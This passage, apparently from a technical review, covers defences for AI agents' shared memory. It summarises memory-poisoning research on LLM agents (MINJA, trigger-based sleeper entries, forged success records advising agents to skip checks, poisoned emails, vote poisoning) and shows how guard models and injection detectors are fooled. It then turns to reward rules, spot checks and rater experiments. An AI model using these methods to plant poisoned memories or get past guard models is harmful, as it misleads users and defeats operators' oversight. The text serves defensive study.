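| False ratings | Approves a bad entry or rejects a good one | The truth, if they try the entry | Attackers who care about the reward may stop |
| Hidden harm | Stores an entry that does harm only later, or only for certain requests | "Worked" | Nothing |
| Unrated writes | Gets the agent to store an entry that nobody rates | Nothing, until someone uses the entry | Nothing at the time of writing |
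| Misled AI raters | Words an entry so that the AI model judging it approves | "Worked", because that is what the model concluded | Nothing, if the other raters make the same mistake |

One attack can combine several of these.

### False ratings

Code assistants are an early example. They record whether programmers accept, dismiss or correct each suggestion, and some use this feedback to improve later suggestions. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) attacked two such systems in *FDI*. One was their reconstruction of Jigsaw, a code generator that retrieves earlier users' corrections and puts them in the model's context, much as an agent retrieves memory entries. They submitted malicious "corrections" that made it suggest dangerous commands and harmful links. The other system kept training its model on user feedback, and a small number of crafted samples made it suggest vulnerable code.

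In the first system, a correction is both the entry and its rating, so nobody else judges it. Systems may filter what they collect, for example by dropping code with syntax errors. But Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can work out what the filter allows by submitting several kinds of test sample and seeing which ones take effect. An attacker could probe a rating gate's threshold in the same way.

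*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user's upvotes and downvotes can be enough to make a model favor false statements. The attacker gets a model to produce both true and false statements, then upvotes the false ones. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack.

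Votes from other users did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned votes among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't counter the false claim. Even many honest raters offer little protection unless some of them rate the same item as the attacker.

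The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it didn't repeat the invented facts even when 2,000 of 5,000 votes were poisoned. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 votes, the invented facts appeared in 16% of answers.

These votes changed the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output), not a memory store. That makes the damage harder to repair, because an operator can simply delete a bad memory entry, while removing the effect of 200 votes usually means retraining the model without them.

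In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked memory stores themselves, using a method called MINJA. An ordinary user of an agent with shared memory words requests so that the agent records faulty reasoning, for example that it should replace one product with another. When a later user asks for the first product, the agent retrieves the record and imitates it. In tests on three agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on average 98.2% of attempts produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' requests then led to the reasoning the attacker wanted.

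Of the three agents, only the online shopping agent used ratings to decide what to store. It stores a record only if the user is satisfied with the result, but attackers rate the malicious records they create. When this agent ran on GPT-4, the attack redirected 77% of victims' requests, and with GPT-4o it redirected 99%. On a health-records agent that stores everything, the figures were 57% when the attacker swapped patients and 90% when the attacker swapped medicines.

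Peer prediction and the related rules can't score a lone rating, so to use them here the operator would have to hold back each new record until other users had tried it. A false approval would then cost the attacker part of the reward, which might deter someone who rates for money and has little to gain from the record. Someone who wants to sell a product or harm a patient would accept the loss unless the operator offered more than they stood to gain, which is usually expensive.

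If the gate releases records first and collects ratings afterwards, honest raters can still get a bad record removed, but only after it has harmed some of them. Suppose the index formula described at the start uses a forecast of 0.5, which counts as four observations, and a threshold of 0.45. Two reports of failure remove the record if the attacker has approved it once, but it takes 13 if the attacker has approved it from ten accounts. Each report comes from a user who has already received a bad result.

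### Entries that work for every honest rater

Holding records back for testing would catch fewer of MINJA's malicious records than one might expect. Each concerns a particular product, patient, medicine or term, so raters who test it with other requests will probably see nothing wrong. When Dong and colleagues tried requests that didn't mention the targeted item, average performance fell by less than two percentage points for the shopping and health-records agents, but by ten points for an agent that answers exam questions.

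Some victims won't notice the harm. A shopper can see that the wrong product has arrived, but a clinician who gets a plausible answer about the wrong patient may honestly report that it worked.

Other attacks use sleeper entries, which stay dormant until a particular kind of request arrives. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tie the entry to a trigger, a short string of words chosen so that the agent retrieves the entry only when a request contains those words. They tested personal, medical and financial assistants, each with 2,000 ordinary entries and one poisoned entry.

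The assistants used three memory systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) that pick out what seems important in a conversation and rewrite it before storing it. This rewriting broke up the chains of reasoning that MINJA depends on, but the trigger survived because it was worded to look like a name. The table gives the range across the three assistants.

| Memory system | MINJA succeeds | MemPoison succeeds | Accuracy on ordinary questions, no attack | Accuracy on ordinary questions, MemPoison entry stored |
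|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 11–26% | 89–90% | 87–91% | 87–89% |
| LangMem | 1–3% | 77–83% | 86–94% | 84–94% |
| Mem0 | 3–14% | 91–95% | 91–94% | 89–96% |

The attack also worked when newer models ran the agent, succeeding 85% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The last two columns show why ratings can't catch this entry. Without the trigger, users get answers about as good as before, and the agent rarely retrieves the poisoned entry, so they rarely get to rate it. Wang and colleagues report that the attack also withstands common defences such as paraphrasing text and filtering out unusual wording.

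Some records become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when something triggers them later. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *MemPoison*, show that filters that check records as they are written to memory let these through. Raters who judge one record at a time would miss them too.

A third kind of entry gives harmful advice openly. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted fake records of past successes that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on a dataset and marking them as passed. Someone who follows this advice gets a finished job with no error message and would probably approve it. The planted records also carried labels such as "validated" and "safe", so a gate that relies on an entry's own labels would accept a forged rating.

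Srivastava and He tested a data-analysis agent whose memory held 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. Across 12 everyday requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were poisoned, so 9% of the store made up 48% of retrievals. They measured only what the agent retrieved, not whether it then took the shortcuts in the poisoned records.

Honest ratings can make a poisoned entry look better than a sound one. Suppose a poisoned fix works for 99 of the 100 raters in the running example and harms the other. If everyone rates honestly, it gets 99 approvals and a sound fix gets about 80, so any approval threshold that keeps the sound fix also keeps the poisoned one. The surprisingly popular rule keeps the poisoned fix too, because raters who saw it work forecast 80% approval and it gets 99%.

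The reward may also discourage the one person who was harmed from reporting the failure. If that rater realises the attack was targeted, they expect 99% of their peers to report "worked". Under the Brier rule, they then earn about 0.28 on average for reporting the failure and about 0.91 for hiding it. A rater who doesn't suspect an attack would still report the failure, but one such report among 99 approvals wouldn't change the gate's decision.

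Ratings would help only if the victim noticed the harm, traced it to the entry and could rate that entry again, and if the gate gave that one report far more weight than the approvals. But if one report could outweigh 99 approvals, any attacker could remove any good entry.

### Writes that nobody rates

Many agents store information without asking anyone. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which this happens:

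1. The agent follows an instruction to remember something.
2. The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant, and it decides what qualifies.
3. The agent summarises a session when it ends or becomes too long for the model's context.
4. The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

In each case, the stored content may come from a web page, document or email that an outsider wrote. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 such attacks, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether each attack got an entry stored and whether a stored entry changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. The last row of the table combines the two results, averaged over the types of attack.

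| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attack gets an entry stored | 34% | 67% |
| Stored entry changes a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attack achieves both | 5% | 43% |

HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The difference was largest for plausible false facts that came with no instruction to store them. HERMES stored 65% of these and OpenClaw stored 8%.

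Personal assistants are exposed to memory poisoning because anyone can send them an email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to assistants built on five memory systems and four language models. In 16 scenarios, each repeated five times, the assistants stored about 98% of the attacks. About 60% later changed what the assistant did, for example by making it send a message to the wrong address.

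A reward rule can't affect these attacks until someone rates the entry. The operator could route every write through the gate, but the memories are mostly private to a single user, so there is usually no second rater to compare reports with. A shared memory would have other raters, but a false address or policy might still look plausible to all of them.

Users could instead rate entries after the agent has started using them, but by then the poison may have spread. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) poisoned a single tool result and followed the agent through its later tasks. They ran 155 task sequences in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat (Slack), with five memory systems. When all the tasks came from one of these areas and GPT-5.6-Luna ran the agent, the poison affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model refined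 the attack's wording for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

While working on tasks, the agent sometimes copied the poison into new entries or previously harmless ones. With A-Mem and the refined attack, such copies appeared in 63% of the later tasks for which the agent retrieved any poison. If bad ratings remove only the original entry, the copies stay in the store with no bad ratings of their own. The gate would have to record which entries influenced each new one, and reconsider all the linked entries when one turns out to be harmful.

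### When the memory is already full

Some of the highest attack success rates come from tests on memory stores that were almost empty when the attack began. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent. They tried to make the agent answer a question about one patient with another patient's data.

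| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records already stored | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct records, more attack attempts, and the agent retrieves ten records instead of three | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six correct records concerned the targeted patient, but they resembled the victim's question more closely than the poisoned records did, so the agent retrieved them first. The experiment used 50 versions of the attack but only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact figures may not apply to other cases.

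Larger tests suggest the protection varies a lot. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate at swapping patients fell from 69% to 31%, but its success rate on the shopping agent stayed at about 98%. Yang and colleagues gave their agents a history of about 50 harmless conversations before starting sequences that mixed all four areas of work. The poison then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with the memory system Letta. With another system, Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

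Competition from harmless entries affects sleeper entries less, because the attacker designs the trigger to differ from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found that requests containing the trigger retrieved the poisoned entry more than 95% of the time, even with 7,000 harmless entries in the store.

Honest ratings could therefore help indirectly, even if no rater sees the poisoned records, because a gate that keeps correct records may help them crowd out the poisoned ones. This would work best for subjects many users ask about, and worst for an obscure product or a new patient with no correct records yet.

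### AI raters that read the entry

An operator may use a language model as the rater, because it can judge every new entry before the agent uses it. Sunil and colleagues tested a guard model that gave each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the code looked safe, whether it was relevant and whether the answer was correct. Further checks screened for dangerous code and known attack phrases. The researchers sent the agent 101 malicious requests designed to redirect it from one patient to another.

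With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, the memory filter rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, all of which scored 0.4 or less. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted candidate scored 1.0. Raising the threshold wouldn't have kept the poisoned entries out, because they already had the highest possible score.

The guard's instructions also matter. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious requests, first with instructions written for the health-records attack and then with general ones.

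| Agent | Attacks flagged, specific instructions | Attacks flagged, general instructions | Harmless requests flagged, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients swapped | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Health records, medicines swapped | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

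An attack's tone can also determine whether a detector catches it. When Torres and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to look for hidden instructions, it caught 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests.

Rewarding these models for honesty wouldn't fix their mistakes, since a misled model that reports its conclusion is already honest. Scoring raters against each other may even reward the mistake. Suppose two copies of the Gemini guard judge the same 151 candidates identically. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each copy earns about 0.50 per entry on average, close to the rule's maximum, even though they let in 54 poisoned entries. The GPT-4o-mini guard would earn nothing, because it rejected everything.

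Raters built on different models would help to the extent that the same text doesn't mislead all of them. Having AI raters run a fix instead of only reading it would also help, because persuasive wording can't make a broken build pass. They would then have as good a signal as human raters, but they would still miss an entry whose harm appears only later.

### What the defences cost in usefulness

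Several teams have sold or published detectors for prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors on memory attacks and harmless text.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |

When poisoned entries are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more good entries than poisoned ones. Suppose a store receives 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are poisoned. At these rates, PromptArmor would catch about 7 of the 10 and block about 100 good entries, while CommandSans would catch about 5 and block about 4,500. PromptArmor detected 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable instructions or other obvious patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past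 experiences or procedures.

Adapting the detectors to memory attacks improved CommandSans, which then detected 61% of attacks with 9% false alarms, but made PromptArmor slightly worse on both measures.

Torres and colleagues had more success with AM-Sentry, which checks entries when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. In the strictest version, a language model scores each candidate entry on seven criteria, including how much harm the entry could do and how trustworthy its source is. A fixed formula rejects candidates with low scores. A second model then uses the scores and source details to check for signs that the entry misled the first model.

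This check cut the share of poisoned entries stored to 15% on average with three of the four language models, but with the fourth, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%. Adding the check at retrieval brought the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. By comparison, the admission system by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues described at the start, which wasn't designed to detect attacks, let in 84% of the poisoned entries on average.

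The defence only slightly reduced performance in a simulated working week, where the assistants answered questions about meetings, contacts and deadlines and carried out tasks. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and for the assistant built on A-Mem the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. The choice of tools was almost as good as without the defence. The drop was larger with Llama, because it blocked many legitimate entries even under the simplest policy. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and one who did could word an entry to score well on the seven points.

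At the other extreme, a guard in Sunil and colleagues' test rejected all 23 candidates. This kept poison out of the memory but left it empty, so the agent got no benefit from having one.

Srivastava and He propose a different defence, which they haven't tested. The agent would attach a digital signature to each record of a task that it had completed and checked, and later ignore any record without one. This should block records that an attacker writes and plants in the agent's memory. It would do less against MINJA, because in that attack the agent writes the malicious record itself and would sign it if the task appeared to succeed.

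Giving each user a separate memory would keep one user's malicious records away from everyone else, unless the attacker took over another user's account. But users would lose the improvement Hu and colleagues found when users pooled their procedures. Separate memories also wouldn't stop poisoned emails and web pages, which reach each user's agent directly.

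## Spot checks and limits on each rater's influence

An operator can usually test a few memory entries, even if it can't test them all. A spot check is a trusted test of a randomly chosen entry, and the operator can compare the result with the raters' reports. Payment formulas can't influence raters who ignore the reward, but spot checks can help the operator decide whose ratings to use.

### Finding a group worth trusting

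In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar assume that some raters are reliable and the rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The operator doesn't know who is reliable, and nobody gets a reward. Their method aggregates the ratings into a list of entries to keep.

In the simplest version there are *n* raters and *n* entries, each with a quality between 0 and 1. For a stored fix, quality could be the share of people it works for. Each rater rates up to *k* randomly chosen entries, and the operator tests *k*₀ of them. The theorem requires

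$$k \ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\varepsilon^4} \qquad\qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C_2\,\log\left(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon\right)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

- α is the share of raters who are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the operator's on average and their errors are independent.
- β is the share of entries the operator wants to keep.
- ε is the loss of average quality the operator will accept.
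- *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

With probability at least 99%, the operator can then select β*n* entries whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best β*n* entries. Neither formula contains *n*, so a store of a million entries needs no more tests than a store of 100,000.

The method works as follows:

1. The system arranges the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each entry. Most cells are empty.
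2. For each rater, it estimates which entries that rater would put in the top β. It looks for estimates that fit the ratings while keeping the number of different patterns among the rows small. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows should look alike.
3. The operator tests *k*₀ random entries and scores each row by how well its chosen entries did.
4. The system averages the best-scoring α*n* rows and turns the result into a list.

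Step 2 is necessary because two raters may not rate any of the same entries in a large store. It also limits how many entries each row can select. Without that limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the store would have more influence than an honest rater who approved only a tenth of it.

The operator should test entries only after all the ratings are in, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the results.

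### Why some tests are unavoidable

Suppose 40 of 100 raters are reliable and an attacker controls the other 60. The attacker can make 40 accounts behave exactly like the reliable raters, but with the fixes shuffled, so that these accounts rate fix 52 as reliable raters would rate fix 17, and so on through the store. Both groups are the same size, agree equally well among themselves and make errors equally often, so no formula that uses only the ratings can determine which group is reliable.

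The operator can break the tie by testing fixes that the groups disagree on. If more than half of the raters are reliable, the attacker doesn't have enough accounts to make an equally large copy of the reliable group.

A few tests are enough because the operator only has to choose between a few large groups. If 40% of raters are reliable, at most two separate groups can be that large. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) makes a similar point, that the number of trusted data points needed to choose from any list of candidate answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

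### How many entries to test

The table shows how the requirements grow if 40% of raters are reliable and the operator wants to keep half of the entries. It sets both unknown constants to 1, so the growth from row to row is more informative than the absolute numbers.

| Acceptable loss of average quality (ε) | Entries the operator tests | Entries each rater tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 161 | 19,531 |
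| 0.10 | 782 | 312,500 |
| 0.05 | 3,684 | 5,000,000 |

Halving the acceptable loss multiplies the operator's tests by nearly five and each rater's by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the operator's number is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β, as it is here. They think the raters' number is probably much higher than necessary, and suggest that a formula giving about 230 in the middle row might be possible. No user will test 312,500 fixes, so for now the theorem shows only that a few trusted tests can be enough in principle.

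More tests are needed when reliable raters are worse at telling good fixes from bad ones. Suppose they approve a good fix 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, instead of matching the operator's own average ratings. The general version of the theorem then allows an error three times as large. To bring the error back down, the operator would need at least nine times as many tests, and each rater would need 81 times as many.

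The guarantee also covers only average quality. Suppose the best half of a 10,000-entry store consists of fixes that each work for 80% of people. With ε at 0.10, the operator's list of 5,000 could include 625 fixes that work for nobody and still meet the guarantee.

An attacker can exploit this to protect a single bad entry. If the attacker's 60 accounts agree with the reliable raters about every other entry, they score just as well in step 3 and may supply most of the rows in the final average. With 782 tests in a store of 10,000 entries, the operator has only about an 8% chance of testing the bad one.

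Meister and Valiant (2017) showed in *A Data Prism* that an even smaller share of reliable raters can be enough. If each rater judges ten random entries and reliable raters make no mistakes, just over 1 in 1,024 raters needs to be reliable. If reliable raters are wrong 20% of the time, the share rises to about 1 in 110. The number of tests the operator must run still doesn't increase with the size of the store, but even if each rater judges only two entries, a store of 10,000 needs on the order of 100 million raters.

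Meister and Valiant also explain why the operator can't expect to get every entry right. Suppose the ratings show only that no group of ten fixes is entirely bad. The store then has at most nine bad fixes, but they could be any nine. To find them, the operator would have to test a constant fraction of the store, so the work grows with the store's size. The operator faces much the same problem when a store has a handful of poisoned entries.

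### Paying by spot checks alone

Spot checks can also motivate raters who do care about the reward. The operator might combine them with peer prediction, scoring some reports against a trusted test and the rest against another rater's report. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that dropping the peer comparison and giving a fixed reward for every unchecked report can be better.

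Gao and colleagues start from the problem of rating by first letter. They assume that raters can either spend effort to learn an entry's quality or effortlessly observe something irrelevant that everyone sees identically, such as its name. They prove that for any rule that works without knowing how raters' observations are related, there are situations in which raters are better off, after accounting for effort, if they all report the irrelevant observation.

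With spot checks alone, each rater's payment doesn't depend on the other raters. If *c* is the cost of testing an entry, honest testing becomes the best choice once the chance of a check exceeds

$$p = \frac{c}{E_{\text{honest}} - E_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

where the two *E*s are the average payments for a checked report, with and without testing.

In the running example, suppose the operator scores checked reports by Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, with a trusted test in place of the peer. An honest rater averages 0.178, and one who rates by first letter averages zero. If testing takes a rater $2 of effort and the operator pays 100 times the score in dollars, the operator must check each report with a chance of at least 2/17.8, or about 11%.

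If the operator instead uses the same formula to compare each unchecked report with a peer's, raters who all go by first letter earn $50 on each unchecked report. Honest raters earn $17.80 minus the $2 per report, whether or not it is checked. For honesty to pay more, the operator must check enough reports to eliminate most of the $50 payments.

| Multiplier | Checks needed, flat payment otherwise | Checks needed, peer comparison otherwise |
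|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 65% |

The flat payment also gives the stronger guarantee, because honesty is then each rater's best strategy whatever the others do. With peer comparison, rating by first letter is still an equilibrium at 68%, but it no longer pays more than honest rating.

Gao and colleagues proved that using spot checks alone never requires more checks than combining them with peer prediction, provided the peer prediction mechanism meets one condition. The shortcut must be an equilibrium that pays more than honesty when there are no checks and testing takes no effort. They showed that this holds for output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, correlated agreement and several others, when the observation raters get without effort is evenly spread over the possible answers. It also holds for the robust Bayesian truth serum with a symmetric scoring rule.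 Their result doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' original peer prediction, which requires the operator to know the prior.

The comparison depends on what the operator wants. With peer comparison, honesty can be an equilibrium without any checks, so the extra checks are only needed to make it the equilibrium with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks and treat rewards as free, which suits grades or badges better than cash. They had used spot checks with a flat reward for three years in a large class where students graded each other, and report that this worked well.

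### The case for keeping peer comparison

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object to three of these assumptions. The first is that a rater's total pay is the sum of the payments for each item. A tournament, which pays raters according to how many others they outscore, often gets more effort for the same money. The second is that the payment formula is fixed. An operator can make the share of items it must check as small as it likes by raising payments, so that share means little unless payments are limited. The third is that lazy raters all see exactly the same signal, one that takes no effort to get.

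The objection about payments matters less in the running example. Multiplying payments by ten nearly eliminates the need for checks when the other reports earn a flat amount, but barely reduces it when they earn a peer score. The third assumption matters more, because without a shared shortcut, lazy raters cannot earn more than honest ones under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

Xu and colleagues measure a peer-based rule by the share of items an operator would have to check to motivate raters equally well. They simulated 50 raters and 500 items, with 50 items per rater and four possible answers, and paid raters by tournament. At moderate effort, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum did better than checking 60% of the items. Correlated agreement and two versions of the mutual information rule did slightly worse than checking 50%. The determinant rule did poorly because its scores are noisy.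 All the peer-based rules did worse when everyone made little effort, because the peers' reports were then poor evidence.

These results favour peer comparison for raters who are lazy but otherwise honest. The simulated raters always reported what they saw, and less effort only made their observations more random, so they couldn't coordinate on names. Xu and colleagues accept that shared shortcuts remain a serious problem in practice. They give the example of people rating chatbot answers, who find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

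Spot checks alone also become expensive in a large crowd. If the operator checks 11% of reports, ten times as many raters means ten times as many checks, unless the operator raises payments and checks a smaller share. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) compare this to ticket inspections on trains, where rare inspections require very large fines. Their method instead checks a fixed number of raters against trusted tests, then uses those raters to assess others, who can assess others in turn.

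For example, suppose trusted tests have shown that Ana approves 80% of sound fixes and no broken ones. In the running example, every fix she approves is sound, and a fix she rejects is equally likely to be sound or broken. Ben has rated many of the same fixes, and approved 80% of those Ana approved and 40% of those she rejected. Since the fixes Ana approved are all sound, Ben approves 80% of sound fixes. Half the fixes she rejected are also sound, and 80% of that half accounts for the full 40%, so he approves no broken ones.

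The system pays Ben his approval rate for sound fixes minus his approval rate for broken ones, which is 0.8 here. If he had rated by first letter, he would have approved half of each and earned nothing. If Ana had rated by first letter, her results on the trusted tests would have shown it, and the system wouldn't have used her ratings to assess anyone.

Goel and Faltings proved that honest testing is then a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. Their proof assumes that the operator knows what share of fixes is sound, that raters have many fixes in common, that their errors are independent, and that each rater treats all the fixes in a batch the same way. An attacker who rates honestly except on one fix breaks the last assumption and still earns nearly full pay.

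### Making raters earn their influence

Another approach limits how much each rater can change a decision until that rater has a good record. Resnick and Sami introduced one such method, the influence limiter, in 2007 and summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). They designed it for websites that recommend books, films or articles, but it could also forecast whether a stored fix will work for a particular user.

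Each new rating changes the forecast. When the user later tries the fix and rates it, the system checks whether each earlier rating made the forecast better or worse. A rater who has improved past forecasts may change the next one more. The system caps the damage a rater's next rating could do at the total improvement from their earlier ratings, minus any damage from those ratings, plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*, where *c* is the total damage the operator will accept and *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand.

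Suppose *c* is 1, *n* is 100, and the system measures damage by squared error. A new rater has an allowance of 0.01. The forecast for a fix is 50%, and the new rater's approval would normally raise it to 80%. If the fix then failed, the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.64, far more than the allowance permits, so the system raises the forecast only to 51%. If the fix works, the error falls slightly and the rater's allowance nearly doubles, to about 0.02.

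If this keeps happening, the rater has full influence after six correct ratings. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the system has to start each rater with an allowance of 0.0001, and an honest rater then needs 13 correct ratings for full influence.

In Resnick and Sami's system, each account can do at most *c*/*n* of net damage, so *n* fake accounts together can do at most *c*, however many honest raters there are. Raters who improve forecasts have the most influence, so someone who wants influence has a reason to rate honestly. The system doesn't require paying anyone.

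With this protection, the system ignores part of what new honest raters report. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they proved that any method with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case. A fake account that guesses at random can look like a well-informed rater for a while, so the system has to restrict both until it has seen enough ratings. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a system with this protection has to ignore every rater.

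A memory store could lose a lot of information this way, because someone who rates only three fixes will never get past the early stage, and most of what they report will be lost. A rater's record also applies to only one user, or one group that receives the same recommendations, so the rater has to earn influence separately with each. Resnick and Sami leave open how to combine these records safely. The operator could use its own spot checks in place of a user's ratings and keep one record per rater for the whole store, but it would have to test enough entries for raters to build up a record.

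The limit applies to net damage, not the damage to any one entry. An attacker can rate honestly for months and then use all the accumulated influence to approve one harmful fix. By the system's measure, the attacker has still done more good than harm.

Fake accounts may also go unpunished for rejecting a good fix. If they lower its forecast so far that the agent never uses it, no user tries it and the system gets no evidence that the accounts were wrong. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as an open problem. They also measure only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker could use one rating to mislead forecasts that combine it with later ratings.

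*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user and protects every group of honest users at the same time. Groups with incompatible needs, such as Linux and Windows users, could therefore share one system. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users.

### When the harm comes after the check

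All of these methods treat a trusted test or a user's later rating as the truth, which is a problem with sleeper entries. If a sleeper entry passes the operator's test because nothing triggered it, Steinhardt and colleagues' method counts it as good, and raters who approve it look reliable.

Suppose one entry in a store of 10,000 is poisoned and does harm on 1% of requests. An operator that tests 782 random entries once each has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the harm. Even if the operator suspected the right entry, it would need 299 tests with different requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the harm depends on a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows, ordinary requests will almost never reveal it.

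Paying by spot checks, like peer prediction, may discourage a victim from reporting harm. With the payments in the earlier example, a rater whose report is checked loses about $32 on average for reporting "failed" and earns about $32 for reporting "worked".

Under the influence limiter, an attacker can gain influence by approving a sleeper entry, because the entry works for most users who try it. If a victim later changes their rating, the system can reduce the attacker's influence, but only after the harm is done. The bound also limits forecast errors without accounting for how much harm each one causes, so an entry that wastes ten minutes can count the same as one that sends a patient's records to a stranger.

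A better test can catch bad records that repeating the same test would miss. Srivastava and He's planted records would pass a test for error messages every time, but testing whether the agent really ran its checks on the dataset would reveal the problem on the first try.

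## Experiments with people and language models as raters

The theorems about reward rules assume that raters work out which report earns the most and submit it. Researchers have tested this assumption on paid online workers, psychologists and students, and more recently on language models.

### Trick or treat

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, with 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers. The instructions described children who visit one of two houses on Halloween without knowing which. One house gives M&M's to 20% of visitors and gummy bears to the rest, while the other gives M&M's to 70%. Each child gets one sweet in secret, and a clown pays the children according to what they all claim to have received.

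Each player's signal is the sweet they get, and their report is the sweet they claim to have. A player who gets M&M's thinks another player has a 59% chance of having them too. For gummy bears, the chance of a match is 66%. Because both chances are above 50%, honesty is an equilibrium even under plain output agreement.

The same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's earlier claims. Each earned a dollar for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

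| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| One peer, equal pay for both matches | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Three peers, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | 11% on random claims, under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
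| Three peers, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games started with everyone claiming M&M's, so most of these groups learned to do it as they played. Under the second rule, groups preferred gummy bears, even though both sweets paid the same. In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately chosen gummy bears after realising that others were more likely to have them. In a memory store where most fixes work, raters would find it just as easy to settle on "worked".

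The last two rules use Jurca and Faltings' method of comparing each report with three others. These rules kept most groups from making a unanimous claim but didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin.

Another 411 people got a flat $0.90 per round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with 15% to 20% of people under the three peer-prediction rules for which Gao and colleagues report a figure.

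This comparison favours flat pay, because an honest claim took no effort and the people on flat pay gained nothing by lying. They also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the payment rule and of watching other players. The instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Kong and colleagues add that players saw only the payments and that nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium. An operator who wanted honest ratings would have good reason to tell raters this.

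### Counting cameras

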